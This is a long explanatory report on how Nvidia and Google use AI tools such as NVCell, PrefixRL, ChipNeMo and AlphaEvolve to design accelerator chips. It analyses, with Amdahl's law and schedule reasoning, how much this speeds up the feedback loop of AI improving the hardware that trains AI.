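# AI Designing the Chips That Train AI: Nvidia's GTC 2026 Remarks and the Hardware Feedback Loop

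## What Nvidia's chief scientist said, and how an AI chip is made

Developers train and run large AI models on accelerators, chips designed mainly for that work. Nvidia sells the best-known ones, its graphics processing units (GPUs), and Google designs its own, called Tensor Processing Units (TPUs). Both companies now use AI to help design their next chips. This could create a hardware feedback loop, in which AI helps design better AI chips, those chips train and run better AI, and that AI helps design the next chips. How fast the loop could run depends on how much of a chip's development AI can speed up and how long the rest takes.

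Much of the recent discussion goes back to an on-stage conversation between Bill Dally, Nvidia's chief scientist, and Jeff Dean, chief scientist of Google DeepMind and Google Research, on March 18, 2026, at Nvidia's annual GTC conference in San Jose. Nvidia's *GTC 2026 Recommended Sessions* lists the event as "Advancing to AI's Next Frontier", and chip design took up only part of it. That part spread through the technology press in April, mostly because of one remark that a job that used to take eight engineers ten months now takes one night.

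### The claims

The job is cell library porting. A chip's logic consists largely of standard cells, small ready-made circuits such as logic gates, which recur millions of times across the chip. Each new process node (a generation of chip manufacturing technology) has its own transistor sizes and design rules, so somebody has to redraw every cell. Dally, quoted most fully in PC Gamer's *Not that we should be at all surprised, but Nvidia leans on*, said the library has 2,500 to 3,000 cells and that porting it used to take 80 person-months. NVCell, a program based on reinforcement learning (trial and error with a numerical reward), now does the work overnight on one GPU. Dally said its cells match or beat the human-designed ones in size, power and delay.

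Nvidia first showed NVCell in 2021, according to DeepLearning.AI's *How Nvidia Uses AI to Design Chips*. An older Nvidia post, *Silicon Express Lanes*, already described it as doing in a couple of days what took a ten-person team months. If Nvidia's engineers adopted it soon after 2021, part of the saving is already in chips the company has shipped, and treating that part as a future speedup would count it twice.

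Dally's next example was the adder, the circuit that sums two binary numbers. Engineers have argued since the 1950s about the best way to handle the carries, the digits that move from one column to the next. Nvidia's PrefixRL program treats the problem like an Atari game, in Dally's comparison. It searches for an adder that is just fast enough to meet its time limit and otherwise uses as little space and power as possible. Dally called the results "totally bizarre" and said they were 20 to 30 percent better than human designs. Unlike NVCell's overnight run, PrefixRL improves the chip rather than getting it finished sooner, because smaller adders leave space and power for other circuits.

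ChipNeMo and BugNeMo are large language models that Nvidia trained further on its own documents, including the architecture specifications and RTL of every GPU it has designed. RTL, or register-transfer level, is code that engineers use to describe what a chip's circuits do before they create the physical layout. Nvidia started from Llama 2 models with 7 and 13 billion parameters, which are now small and old. But *How Nvidia Uses AI to Design Chips* reports that in Nvidia's 2023 paper, the resulting models equaled or beat a general model five times their size on a range of chip-design tasks. Their uses are fairly modest. A junior designer can ask ChipNeMo how a texture unit works instead of interrupting a senior colleague. Computer Weekly adds that the model also summarizes bug reports and routes them to the right designer. Dally's quoted remarks include no figure for the hours saved.

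For architecture, Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia says AI cuts 10-month, eight-engineer GPU design task to overnight job* describes how agents (AI programs that carry out multi-step tasks on their own) run large numbers of experiments on possible designs and narrow down the options. It says this greatly speeds up early decisions, but again gives no number.

Dally described an aim for design verification, which means checking before manufacture that a design does what it should, but he claimed no result. He called verification the "long pole" and said Nvidia is looking at how AI could prove designs correct more quickly. The press garbled parts of the talk (Tom's Hardware printed NVCell as "NB-Cell"), so the period he was referring to has to be inferred. PC Gamer quotes him as saying that Nvidia has "the F model", an executable model of the GPU "where we tape out the design", which makes little sense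 as printed. But he goes on to say that Nvidia would like to collapse "that space", so he most likely meant the time between having an executable model of the GPU and tape-out, when the finished design goes to the factory. On this reading, Dally said that verification is the longest part of that period, not of the whole process from first idea to working data center.

Dally's most ambitious hope is to say "Design me a new GPU", go skiing for a couple of days and find it done, but he admitted that this is a long way off. He expects such a system to have a master agent that hands work to specialized sub-agents, which would negotiate with one another and hold "the same kind of meetings we have" (*What's coming next for LLMs and AI agents?*, 2026). By mid-October 2026, Nvidia and ChipAgents, a startup that automates chip design, had released a benchmark for AI models on design tasks, and the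 best agent, which ran on Anthropic's Fable 5.1, scored 16.6 percent, according to The Information's *Nvidia and ChipAgents Launch Evaluation For AI-Powered Chip Design*. ChipAgents made the test hard on purpose, so the score doesn't measure how much of a designer's ordinary work AI can handle, but it does suggest that AI is still far from designing a GPU on its own.

### From idea to data center

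Cell porting is one of many jobs between the first idea for a chip and a working data center. Some of the work is thinking, which AI might take over or speed up, and some is computing, which faster machines and better software can shorten. Much of it is physical processing, and its pace depends on machines, materials and chemistry.

Chip design begins with the architecture. Architects decide how many arithmetic units the chip will have, which number formats it will handle, how much memory it will have and how fast the connection to that memory will be. In a lecture at the National University of Singapore, posted in June 2026 as *NUS120 Distinguished Speaker Series* (2026), Dally described much of this as setting ratios. Generating text with a language model takes a lot of memory traffic and little math, so a chip with the wrong balance leaves arithmetic units idle. Because the chip will come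 out years later, architects also have to predict what AI models will look like by then. They test their ideas on software models of the chip, which takes a good deal of computing.

Choices at this stage have improved performance more than advances in manufacturing have. In his lecture, Dally described a 5,000-fold rise in the performance of a single Nvidia GPU over 12 years. Finer manufacturing contributed a factor of about 3. Shorter number formats contributed a factor of 32, a method for skipping zeros a factor of 2, and using two pieces of silicon per GPU instead of one another factor of 2. That leaves a factor of roughly 13 for instructions that do more arithmetic at a time. This is mildly encouraging for the feedback loop, since most of the gain came from ideas, which AI might supply. But Dally said that some of the easy steps are gone. He called going from 32-bit to 16-bit numbers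 "really easy" and said getting below 4 bits will be harder.

Next, engineers write the RTL in a language such as Verilog. The code describes which values move where at each tick of the chip's clock, and what logic acts on them. This step takes thought, and it is close enough to ordinary programming that language models can help. How useful that help is depends on which part of the code they work on. Dally recalled a custom bioinformatics chip whose core algorithm a person could write in Verilog in an afternoon. The rest of the chip was the hard part, especially the memory system and the network that moves data across the chip.

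Verification overlaps with the RTL work and continues after most of the code is written. Engineers simulate the design, run it on emulators (large machines that imitate the chip much faster than ordinary simulation) and prove some of its properties mathematically. People write the tests, computers run them, and people trace each failure to its cause. Verification takes a long time because a chip can be in far more states than anyone can try, and a mistake in finished silicon is expensive.

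Physical layout turns the RTL into geometry. Engineers do this with electronic design automation (EDA) software, the general name for programs used to design and check chips. The software translates the code into a network of standard cells, places the cells and routes the wires between them. Engineers then adjust and rerun it until signals arrive on time and the chip stays within its power limit. Computers do most of the work in this stage, under human direction. This stage needs the finished cell library, though architects and RTL writers can do most of their work without it.

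Tape-out itself takes no time. Nvidia sends a file with the chip's geometry to a factory, usually one of TSMC's in Taiwan. The interviewer in *Jensen Huang* (2026), a conversation with Nvidia's chief executive, suggested that Nvidia fundamentally makes software and that other companies manufacture it. That is a fair description of what Nvidia hands over, but it leaves out much of the schedule, because everything the customer can plug in is made after Nvidia sends the file.

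TSMC first makes the masks, plates that carry the pattern for each layer of the chip. It then builds up the layers on silicon wafers, repeating a cycle of projecting a pattern, etching, depositing material, cleaning and measuring. This takes months for an advanced chip, and a more capable chip designer doesn't speed up these physical steps.

To become a usable accelerator, a processor die, the piece of silicon that comes off the wafer, must be joined to stacks of high-bandwidth memory (HBM), which SK Hynix, Micron and Samsung make. This step is called advanced packaging, and TSMC's main method for AI chips is CoWoS. An Nvidia Blackwell GPU combines two processor dies, each about as large as the factory's equipment can print, with eight memory stacks. Packaging is also physical processing, and it adds a dependency, because late memory delays the accelerator even if the processor is ready early.

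The first finished chips go to the laboratory for bring-up, where engineers switch them on, test them and get software to run. Bring-up involves physical chips and boards, computing to run the tests, and thinking, often under a lot of pressure, to work out why something fails. If the engineers find an error that software can't work around, they have to correct the design and order a new stepping, a revised version of the chip. The first stepping is A0, and B0 follows after corrections. A new stepping requires new masks for at least some layers and another manufacturing run.

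Volume production repeats wafer processing and packaging on a large scale. This work is physical, and its rate depends on how much factory capacity and memory the chip's designer has secured. Contract manufacturers then assemble the racks, and the data center's operator installs them. This is also physical work, with some software setup at the end. A single Blackwell rack holds 72 GPUs and 36 CPUs, and it can't be used until the building has power, cooling and a network ready for it.

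### The loop and its pace

With these stages filled in, the hardware feedback loop looks like this:

> AI model → architecture → RTL → verification → physical layout → tape-out → masks and wafers → packaging with HBM → bring-up → volume production → installation → better AI model → architecture of the next chip

Dally has also drawn a shorter version of the loop that leaves out the factory and shows only the thinking and computing. Dally (2023), *GPUs, Deep Learning, and Chip Design*, a set of slides for a meeting of DARPA, the US military's research agency, connects GPUs, deep learning and EDA with the words "enable", "enhance" and "accelerate". These links already exist. NVCell runs on an Nvidia GPU. In July 2026, Nvidia announced a 1.5-fold performance gain on its own Vera processors for two widely used verification programs, Cadence's Jasper and Synopsys's VCS (SiliconANGLE, 2026), so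 an Nvidia chip now helps engineers check later ones.

But links of this kind don't automatically get stronger with each cycle. NVCell already finishes overnight, so engineers would still get the result in the morning if the GPU were twice as fast. It is also a narrow program with its own training, so it doesn't improve when the leading language models do. For the loop to reinforce itself, the AI that new chips make possible must also help design the next ones. That suggests language models and agents, the items on Dally's list without numbers.

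A large speedup brings a project's finishing date forward only if it shortens the critical path, the chain of dependent stages that sets the date. Wafer processing can't begin before tape-out, and packaging can't begin before there are dies to package, so a week's delay in either stage delays the project by a week. Cell porting, however, depends mainly on the new node's design rules and can go on while other teams work on architecture and RTL. If Nvidia used to start porting early enough that nobody waited for it, NVCell saved 80 person-months of labor but didn't change the finishing date. If the cell library used to arrive late and hold up the layout, NVCell saved calendar time as well. Dally said how long porting took, but not whether other work had to wait for it. His phrase "long pole", by contrast, does describe work on the critical path, at least up to tape-out.

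The amount of labor doesn't show how much of the schedule porting took up, either. According to the summary of figures in *NUS120 Distinguished Speaker Series*, Dally put the effort to design a new GPU at 3,000 person-years. The 80 person-months for porting come to a little under 7 person-years, or about 0.2 percent of that. Porting's share of the schedule could be larger, because thousands of people may have to wait for the output of eight. Making a wafer, similarly, takes months but almost none of the designers' time.

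For a stage that does lie on the critical path, the arithmetic is known as Amdahl's law. The computer architect Gene Amdahl made the underlying argument in 1967 about programs of which only a part can run on many processors at once. For a schedule it reads:

new time = old time × ((1 − p) + p/s)

Here p is the stage's share of the critical path and s is the factor by which the stage speeds up. If a stage that makes up 10 percent of the schedule becomes ten times faster, the project takes 0.9 + 0.01, or 91 percent, of the old time. If the stage becomes 300 times faster, which is roughly the step from ten months to one night, the project takes a little over 90 percent. Even if the stage took no time at all, the project would still take 90 percent of the old time, so the first tenfold speedup provides nearly all of the possible gain.

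The formula also assumes that the critical path doesn't change, so it gives an upper limit on the saving. If AI shortened verification so much that layout finished last, shortening verification further would save no time until layout sped up too. Dean described a small example of this at GTC, according to Computer Weekly. Human programmers rarely mind how long a C compiler takes to start up, because they are so much slower themselves. When agents program at machine speed, the same start-up time becomes a serious delay.

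## NVCell: porting a cell library in one night

Cell porting is the only job in Dally's talk for which he gave both the time it used to take and the time it takes now. Nvidia's engineers have also described the program behind it in a series of papers and talks, which show when the speedup came and what work people still had to do.

### Why the cells need redrawing

The cells in a library range from AND and OR gates to adders and flip-flops, which each store a single bit. A library has 2,500 to 3,000 cells because designers need many logic functions, most of them in several sizes. A large version can drive a long wire quickly, while a small one saves power. In a typical cell, transistors of two complementary types, PMOS and NMOS, sit in two rows. The metal wires that connect them run in a few lanes called routing tracks.

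Shrinking the old drawings would break the new node's design rules, which set limits such as the minimum gap between two wire ends and the minimum size of a piece of metal. *NVCell* (Ren, Fojtik and Khailany, 2021) points out that designers face far more rules than they used to, and that the hardest ones involve several shapes that were previously independent. Moving a wire to fix one violation can therefore cause another. Wires also have less room to move, since a cell at 5 nanometers or below may have only four or five tracks. *NVCell 2* (Ho, Ho and colleagues, 2023) reports that experienced designers were struggling to deliver libraries on time.

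A usable cell has to be "clean", meaning that it breaks no design rules and its wires match the circuit diagram. Among clean layouts, narrower ones are usually better, because cells sit side by side in rows of fixed height and width therefore determines area. Delay and power matter too. Small differences add up, because the GA100, the chip in Nvidia's A100 GPU, contains 1.7 billion standard cells, according to *Novel Transformer Model Based Clustering Method for Standard Cell Design Automation* (Ho, Chandna and colleagues, 2024).

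### How the 2021 program works

NVCell first places the transistors using simulated annealing, an old search method that makes random changes and keeps the improvements. Early on, it also accepts some changes for the worse so that it doesn't get stuck on a mediocre solution. Each change flips a transistor, swaps two, or moves one elsewhere in its row. The program scores each arrangement on its width, its violations of the technology's constraints, and how hard it looks to wire. The order of the transistors affects the width because neighbors that connect to the same wire can share a contact, while those that don't may need a gap between them.

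Trying to wire every arrangement would take far too long, so NVCell estimates the difficulty instead. For a simple estimate, it draws a horizontal line for each connection, from its leftmost end to its rightmost, and counts how many lines cross each point. But some placements failed even though they had enough tracks, because a transistor's terminal had no way up to the lowest wiring layer. Ren and colleagues therefore trained a neural network to predict whether the router, the part of the program that draws the wires, would succeed. They gave it 20 placements of each training cell and the router's results. The network was right for over 92 percent of the test cases, and using it led to working layouts for another 9.5 percent of the library's cells. It is slow, so NVCell uses it only near the end of the annealing.

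A genetic algorithm then proposes the wiring. The router connects the terminals in random order many times to produce candidate wirings. The algorithm combines pieces of wire from two candidates and adds random changes, and the router fills in any missing connections. The next round starts from the candidates with the fewest missing connections and rule violations.

In each round, a reinforcement learning agent tries to remove violations from the new candidates. It receives a picture of the wires on the lowest layer and the positions of the violations, and each of its moves adds a small piece of metal. This can fix, for example, a wire that is too short to meet the minimum size. The agent gets a small penalty for every move and a large reward for removing violations, so it learns to finish in few moves. Ren (2024), in *Introduction to AI for Chip Design*, gives an example that leaves out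 the penalty. A layout starts with six violations. The first move removes none and earns nothing, the second removes three and earns 3 points, and the third removes the last three and earns another 3.

Ren and colleagues trained this agent on a single flip-flop, and it worked on every other cell they tried. Violations are local patterns, so the same ones appear in different cells. The method also suits porting because the agent only needs a separate checking program to report violations. Some older programs need engineers to write every design rule as an equation or inequality, which makes each new node laborious. With NVCell, engineers still have to add the new rules to the checking program, but they don't have to rewrite the optimizer.

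NVCell relies heavily on conventional search, including annealing, although Dally calls it a program based on reinforcement learning. Ren and colleagues trained a second agent to replace annealing for placing a cell's transistors. It took seconds, while annealing could take more than an hour on complicated cells, and it matched the cell width that annealing achieved on 84 percent of the cells they tested. But the versions Nvidia's researchers described in 2023 and 2024 still used annealing.

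The 2021 program produced clean layouts for over 92 percent of more than 1,000 single-row cells in an industrial library. An earlier workshop version of *NVCell* produced competitive layouts for just over 75 percent. Of the clean cells in 2021, 15 percent were narrower than the library's versions and under 2 percent were wider. That is a good result, but it doesn't fully test the program against human designers, because they hadn't designed every cell in the library to be as narrow as possible. The program couldn't yet handle cells that span more than one row.

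Most cells took between a few seconds and a few minutes on a server with ordinary processors, and the largest took a couple of hours. At an average of two minutes, 1,000 cells would take about 33 hours. Cell layouts don't depend on one another, so ten servers could have finished in an afternoon. Running time was already a minor problem, and the harder one was the 8 percent of cells that the program couldn't finish.

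### Closing the gap

Ho and colleagues tested NVCell 2 on 94 cells that the original NVCell couldn't complete on a 5-nanometer process, and it produced clean layouts for 87.2 percent of them. A new measure of how crowded the contacts are in each part of a cell brought the figure to 27.7 percent on its own. Adding a neural network that predicts congestion across the whole cell raised it to 63.8 percent. The rest of the improvement came from letting the router position the pins instead of fixing them during placement. Pins are the points where a cell connects to the rest of the chip.

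The next version, in 2024, used a transformer, the type of neural network behind language models, to work out which transistors belong next to one another. Grouping them leaves the annealing far fewer arrangements to search. On complex cells, it ran 12.7 times faster than NVCell 2 on average. Ho and colleagues compared all three versions on the same 5-nanometer library of 1,078 cells:

| Version | Clean layouts | Narrower than the library's cell | Wider |
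|---|---|---|---|
| NVCell (2021) | 91.2% | 11.8% | 1.8% |
| NVCell 2 (2023) | 98.8% | 13.7% | 4.3% |
| With transformer grouping (2024) | 100% | 14.5% | 2.2% |

NVCell 2 succeeded on difficult cells partly by making some of them wider, and the transformer version recovered much of that space. The phrase "14.5% smaller cell width" in the 2024 paper's abstract is easy to misread. Ho and colleagues found that 14.5 percent of the cells came out smaller, by varying amounts.

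Part of the problem at 2 nanometers was a lack of examples, because a new node has few clean layouts for a model to learn from. Ho and Ren (2024), in *Large Language Model (LLM) for Standard Cell Layout Design Optimization*, trained one transformer on 124 layouts from the 2-nanometer node and another on 512 from the older 5-nanometer node. The transformer trained on the older node produced clean layouts for 16 of 17 difficult 2-nanometer cells, compared with 13 for the other.

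Ho and Ren then had GPT-3.5, an OpenAI language model, revise the groups of transistors. It read the circuit as text, followed guidance from experienced designers and used small software tools to score its ideas, and NVCell drew the result. All 17 cells came out clean. The headline gain of 23.5 percent in clean layouts amounts to four cells. The headline reduction in area, 19.4 percent, comes from a single cell that shrank from 31 columns to 25, but the average was 4.65 percent. Still, earlier versions had failed on this kind of cell, and GPT-3.5 was already an old model at the time.

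*TOPCELL* (Song, Sun and colleagues, 2026) is a more recent successor from the University of Maryland, with co-authors from Nvidia. It uses a language model one step earlier, to change how the transistors connect. The model picks a wire inside the cell, and an ordinary algorithm rearranges the transistors around it in a way that guarantees the circuit keeps the same function. The researchers trained the model with the help of a neural network that had learned from NVCell 2's results which circuits NVCell 2 could wire. On a 2-nanometer test made up entirely of circuits that NVCell 2 had failed to wire, the changes let it wire 77.3 percent. The researchers had generated these circuits from all the possible logic functions of three inputs, so the figure doesn't translate directly to a production library.

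Song and colleagues also report an average speedup of 85.91 times in a 7-nanometer test of ten cells. That speedup is relative to SO3-Cell, an academic program that searches exhaustively, rather than to NVCell. One cell, for which the time fell from nearly ten hours to about a minute, raises the average a lot. Without that cell the average would be about 33 times, and the median for all ten is about 17.

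General ability helped little, which is the more interesting result for the feedback loop. Before special training, the 7-billion-parameter starting model fixed 53.0 percent of the unwireable circuits, compared with 56.1 percent for GPT-5 and 55.1 percent for Claude Opus 4.1, which were both vastly more capable at most other things. About 18 hours of training on four Nvidia A100 GPUs improved the small model's results far more than switching to a larger model would have. The general models in the test date from 2025, and current ones may well do better. But on this evidence, progress in cell layout depends mostly on specialized training rather than on better general models.

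### When the speedup came

Dally has described the saving at least three times:

| Date | By hand | With NVCell | Left to people |
|---|---|---|---|
| December 2021 | Ten people, months | A couple of days | A few challenging cells |
| 2022 | About ten people, most of a year | A couple of GPUs, a few days | 8 percent of cells |
| March 2026 | Eight people, ten months | One GPU, one night | Not stated |

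The 2021 remark comes from Nvidia's account of a keynote. The 2022 figures appear in PC Gamer's *Nvidia's GPU-powered AI is creating chips with 'better than human design'*, which quotes Dally's talk at that year's GTC. The speedup is roughly 300-fold based on the 2026 figures. If "a few days" meant three, it was already about 100-fold in 2022. By then the program had saved all but two or three of the 300 days, so the later drop from a few days to one night would hardly affect a chip's schedule.

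Nvidia was also using NVCell for real products. Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia GPU Powered AI Improves GPU Designs* took Dally's 2022 remarks as a hint that NVCell had helped with a move from 7 to 5 nanometers. Dally's Nvidia colleague Halepete (2022) was more definite in the talk *Accelerating the Design of Next Generation Computing Systems with GPUs*, which lists NVCell as in "production use in latest technology nodes".

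Halepete's slide gives a much smaller benefit, a twofold improvement in overall productivity, a term he doesn't define. If it refers to the labor needed for a whole library, about 40 of the original 80 person-months remained, or five months of work for eight people. That could be true even though the program completed 92 percent of the single-row cells. The unfinished cells were the hardest, and people also had to check the results and tune the program for multi-row cells, which it could by then handle with some help. On this reading, the speedup in 2022 was closer to 2 times than to 100, and the more important progress came afterward, as the researchers dealt with the remaining cells.

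Slides that Ho and colleagues presented with NVCell 2 in March 2023 also support this. They describe cell layout as "mostly by hand today", though this may refer to the industry as a whole, and list cells taller than one row as future work. By March 2024, the transformer version had produced clean layouts for the entire 5-nanometer test library. So even on the cautious reading, much of the improvement is more than two years old and is already reflected in Nvidia's present pace of development. On the more generous reading, nearly all of it is more than four years old.

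Nvidia hasn't disclosed how much hand work remains in 2026. Dally didn't say whether one night covers every cell or only those the program can finish, or whether it includes the simulations that measure each cell's delay and power. He wasn't sure of the version either. PC Gamer quotes him as telling the audience, "I think we're up to NVCell 2 or 3 now". Nvidia's published tests cover about 1,000 cells at a time, well under half the library he described.

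Nvidia also hasn't said how much work it took to build the program. If four people had worked on it full time for five years, they would have spent 240 person-months, as much as porting three libraries by hand. These figures are hypothetical, but they show that the labor saved on a few ports might not greatly exceed the labor of automating them. The main benefits of a tool like this may be better cells and the freedom to repeat the work.

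### What a fast port is good for

Nvidia has to port its cell library only when it moves to a new process node. It built both its Hopper and Blackwell GPUs on versions of TSMC's 5-nanometer technology, so Blackwell probably needed much less new cell work than Hopper. When Nvidia changes nodes, its engineers can't finish the library until the manufacturer has settled the design rules, however fast their software is.

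Speed may help most with the wait. A factory gives its customers early versions of the rules and revises them while it tunes the process. A team that needs ten months has to start with the early versions and then repair its cells whenever a rule changes. With NVCell, the engineers can update the rule checker and run the whole library again. The time saved depends on how often late revisions used to delay the layout.

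Engineers can also try several libraries before the manufacturing process is fixed, and choose the manufacturing options and the circuits together, which is called design-technology co-optimization (DTCO). One such option is the gear ratio, the ratio of the spacing between transistor gates to the spacing between the vertical wires above them. In *An Extended Study of Gear-Ratio-Aware Standard Cell Layout Generation for DTCO Exploration*, Cheng, Kahng and colleagues (2026) work through a cell that is seven gate spacings wide. It has six columns for vertical wires at equal spacing, ten at a ratio of 3 to 2, and eleven at 5 to 3 (twelve if the designer shifts the wires sideways).

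More columns make a cell easier to wire, but at uneven ratios, a cell that lines up with the chip's wiring grid in one position may be out of line in the next, so the library needs shifted versions of the same cell. The best ratio isn't obvious from any single cell, so Cheng and colleagues generate cells for each option, build larger circuit blocks from them and compare the blocks' area, speed and power. Their program, CPCell, uses constraint programming rather than machine learning. This conventional method can prove a layout is the narrowest possible, and CPCell handles cells with up to 48 transistors. According to their comparison of layout programs, NVCell doesn't support arbitrary gear ratios. This kind of exploration therefore depends partly on ordinary software, not just AI. Samsung's chip division paid for part of the work.

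Ho and colleagues tried something similar at 3 nanometers with two cell designs, one with five routing tracks and the other with four. Fewer tracks allow a shorter cell but leave less room for wires. Without retraining, the transformer version produced clean layouts for all 938 cells of the first design and all 458 of the second. If a full library takes 80 person-months by hand, comparing five designs would take 400 person-months, which hardly anyone would attempt, but with NVCell it takes five nights. The same speed lets designers request special cells for one critical circuit, which would rarely justify weeks of drawing by hand.

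These uses make a chip smaller or more efficient, but they don't get it finished sooner. To compare cell libraries, engineers have to lay out real parts of a chip with them. According to Halepete's slides, a large GPU has hundreds of separate partitions, each with millions of cells, and a single pass of one partition through physical layout takes several days. Even if a new library is ready in the morning, finding out whether it's better can take the rest of the week.

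## Circuits and layouts found by AI at Nvidia and Google

AI can also strengthen the hardware feedback loop by making each chip better, even if the chip doesn't arrive sooner. Nvidia's PrefixRL and Google's AlphaEvolve search for better circuits, while Google's AlphaChip searches for better positions for the large blocks on a chip. Both companies have used such results in products, but it is much harder to find out how much the products improved.

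### PrefixRL: a smaller adder

In each column of a binary sum, two 1s create a carry, a single 1 passes on any carry from the right, and two 0s stop it. The simplest adder works from right to left, so the last of 64 columns has to wait for the other 63. A carry-lookahead adder avoids most of this waiting by working out in advance whether each group of columns will create, pass on or stop a carry.

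A prefix adder is a carry-lookahead adder that builds up these groups in pairs. For each group, the circuit calculates whether the group creates a carry (g) and whether it would pass one on (p). Joining two neighboring groups gives:

g = g(left) or (p(left) and g(right))

p = p(left) and p(right)

The joined group creates a carry if its left half does, or if its right half does and the left half passes it on. Any neighbors can join first, so many pairs can join at once. Six rounds are enough for 64 columns.

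Engineers draw these steps as a prefix graph, in which each node joins two groups. With four columns, numbered 0 to 3 from the right, the simplest graph is a chain of three nodes. Adding a node that joins columns 3 and 2 while another joins 1 and 0 cuts the longest chain to two steps. This makes the adder faster, but the fourth node takes up space. A node that feeds many others is also slow, so the graph with the fewest steps isn't always the fastest. A 64-bit adder has 1,953 optional positions for nodes, which allows up to 2^1953 graphs, a number with 588 digits.

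In *PrefixRL*, Roy, Raiman and colleagues (2022) trained an agent to redesign these graphs by adding or deleting one node per move. It starts from either the chain or a 1960 design with the fewest possible steps. If a new node needs a group that doesn't exist yet, the program adds that group too, and the agent can't delete a node that others depend on. Every graph therefore still computes sums correctly, so the agent can't earn points with a fast but incorrect circuit.

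After each move, ordinary design software turns the graph into logic gates and adjusts their sizes and connections, a step called synthesis. The agent then receives two rewards:

area reward = area before the move − area after it

delay reward = delay before the move − delay after it

Adding the fourth node in the small example would lose points for area and gain points for delay, so whether it is worth adding depends on the weight given to each reward. Roy and colleagues trained agents with 15 different weightings to get a range of adders, from small and slow to large and fast.

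Measuring the synthesized circuit was essential. The researchers also trained agents with a simple formula that counted nodes and estimated delay from the number of connections. By this formula, the agents' designs beat those from an earlier simulated annealing method, using 11.7 percent less area at the shortest delay. But after synthesis, the 1960 design could be both faster and smaller than the agents' designs.

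Training took a lot of computing time because synthesizing each 64-bit graph took about 35 seconds and the agent needed half a million moves. Nvidia's *Designing Arithmetic Circuits with Deep Reinforcement Learning* reports a total of over 32,000 GPU hours for 64 bits, or more than three and a half years on a single GPU, and each GPU needed 256 ordinary processors to support it. Synthesis ran on those processors, so a faster GPU would have sped up only part of the work.

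At equal delay, the best PrefixRL adder was 25 percent smaller than one from a leading commercial design tool. Roy and colleagues also found adders up to 30.2 percent smaller than earlier published designs at 64 bits and up to 16.0 percent smaller at 32 bits, but for most delay targets the 32-bit reduction was only 2 to 8 percent. Dally's 2023 slides show the delay of a 64-bit adder falling from 550 to 320 picoseconds at the same area, a cut of 42 percent. His "20 to 30 percent better" at GTC is a fair summary of the best area results, though the comparison was partly with software rather than with human designers.

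The agent didn't optimize power directly, because simulating it would have taken too much computation. Roy and colleagues at Nvidia found that power closely followed area in these circuits, so smaller adders should also use less power. They also assumed that all the digits arrive at the same time, which often isn't true inside a real chip.

Nvidia's Hopper generation contains nearly 13,000 instances of AI-designed circuits. Roy gave the same figure for the H100 chip in a post quoted in TweakTown's *NVIDIA H100 GPU has nearly 13,000 AI-designed arithmetic circuits*. "Instances" means copies, so there may be far fewer different designs.

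These circuits take up very little of the chip. One of the 64-bit adders that Nvidia shows has an area of 31.4 square micrometers. If that is 25 percent less than the conventional version, the conventional one would take 31.4 / 0.75, or about 41.9, and each replacement would save about 10.5. For 13,000 circuits:

13,000 × 10.5 µm² ≈ 136,500 µm² ≈ 0.14 mm²

The H100's die is a little over 800 square millimeters, so the saving is less than 0.02 percent of the chip's area. This is a rough estimate, because the 13,000 circuits include other types and sizes, and the adder in the example may come from a different process node. But even a saving ten times larger would be under 0.2 percent. The rest of the chip, including its memory, wiring, control logic and multipliers, doesn't shrink when the adders do. Likewise, a faster adder lets the whole chip run faster only if the adder was what limited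 the clock.

Arithmetic matters more for energy than this calculation suggests. According to Dally's slides, fetching and preparing an instruction takes 20 times as much energy as a single multiply-and-add, but only 22 percent as much as the arithmetic in one of the large matrix instructions that AI chips now use. Better arithmetic circuits can therefore save a useful share of the energy in matrix work. Multipliers are the more promising target. Zuo, Zhu and colleagues (2024) apply reinforcement learning to them in *RL-MUL 2.0* and point out that multiplying and accumulating can make up over 99 percent of a neural network's operations.

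### AlphaEvolve: Gemini edits a TPU

Like NVCell, PrefixRL is a narrow program that doesn't improve when language models do. AlphaEvolve is more closely connected to the feedback loop because it uses Gemini, Google's main family of language models, which Google trains on its own TPUs. Google DeepMind's *AlphaEvolve* (2025) describes how Gemini models propose changes to a program and automatic tests score the results. The system stores the programs and uses promising ones in later prompts, so improvements can build on one another. AlphaEvolve works only where software can check and score an answer, which is often possible for circuits.

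Google's engineers gave AlphaEvolve the Verilog code for an already heavily optimized arithmetic circuit in the TPU's matrix multiplication unit. AlphaEvolve found a rewrite that removed unnecessary bits, which Novikov, Vũ and colleagues (2025), in *AlphaEvolve*, describe as a "functionally equivalent simplification". The designers checked that the circuit still did the same job, and Google included the change in an upcoming TPU.

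However, Google's synthesis software, which runs later in the design process, independently found the same saving. The finished chip might therefore have been just as small without AlphaEvolve, so the edit is weak evidence that AI made the TPU better. It did show that a language model could make a correct improvement to production RTL, and finding the saving early gives engineers cleaner code to work with.

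AlphaEvolve's clearest measured gain in 2025 came from software. It improved a kernel (a small program that carries out one operation on an accelerator) that multiplies large matrices for Gemini. The chip must divide each matrix into tiles that fit its memory and arithmetic units, and the best tile size depends on the matrix's shape. AlphaEvolve wrote a rule for choosing the size and tested it on real TPUs. The kernel ran 23 percent faster on average, and Gemini's training time fell by 1 percent.

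Amdahl's law explains the difference between these figures. A kernel that is 23 percent faster takes 1/1.23, or about 81 percent, of its old time. For that to shorten the whole training run by 1 percent, the kernel must have taken up about 5 percent of the original run time.

A 1 percent saving is still valuable when training takes so much computing. Google DeepMind reports that optimizing the kernel took days of automated experiments instead of weeks of expert effort. Google could then use the new kernel on TPUs it already owned, whereas a circuit change has to wait for tape-out, manufacturing and installation. AI can therefore improve the performance of existing accelerators much sooner than it can deliver better ones.

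Google's hardware claims became stronger in 2026. Google DeepMind's *AlphaEvolve* (2026), an update from May, reports that the company's chip designers now regularly use the system to optimize the next generation of TPUs. Jeff Dean adds that it proposed a circuit so counterintuitive and efficient that Google built it into the silicon of those chips. He calls this "TPU brains helping design next-generation TPU bodies". Dean probably meant a newer circuit than the one from 2025, because that change removed unnecessary bits, which is not counterintuitive.

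This is the most direct documented case of a model improving the hardware it runs on. The size of the improvement is unknown because Google hasn't named the chip or given figures for the circuit's area, speed or power. According to TechInsights' *Google Cloud Next ’26* (2026), Google had announced the TPU 8t for training and the TPU 8i for inference (running finished models) in April. Dean may have meant one of these or a later chip.

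Google Cloud goes further, claiming that AlphaEvolve sped up the design of next-generation TPUs by finding more efficient arithmetic circuits. But a more efficient circuit doesn't by itself bring tape-out forward. The claim that AlphaEvolve saved time is better supported for cache replacement policies, the rules that decide which data a chip's fast memory should discard. The 2026 update says AlphaEvolve did in two days what had previously taken people months, but it doesn't say whether that work was on the critical path.

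In the cell-layout tests, a small, specially trained model beat much larger ones, but AlphaEvolve uses general models. Google DeepMind expects it to improve as language models do, especially as they get better at coding. If it does, a better Gemini could lead to a better TPU without anyone building a new specialized program for each circuit. Google hasn't published a test of successive Gemini models on the same TPU circuits, which would show how strong this effect is.

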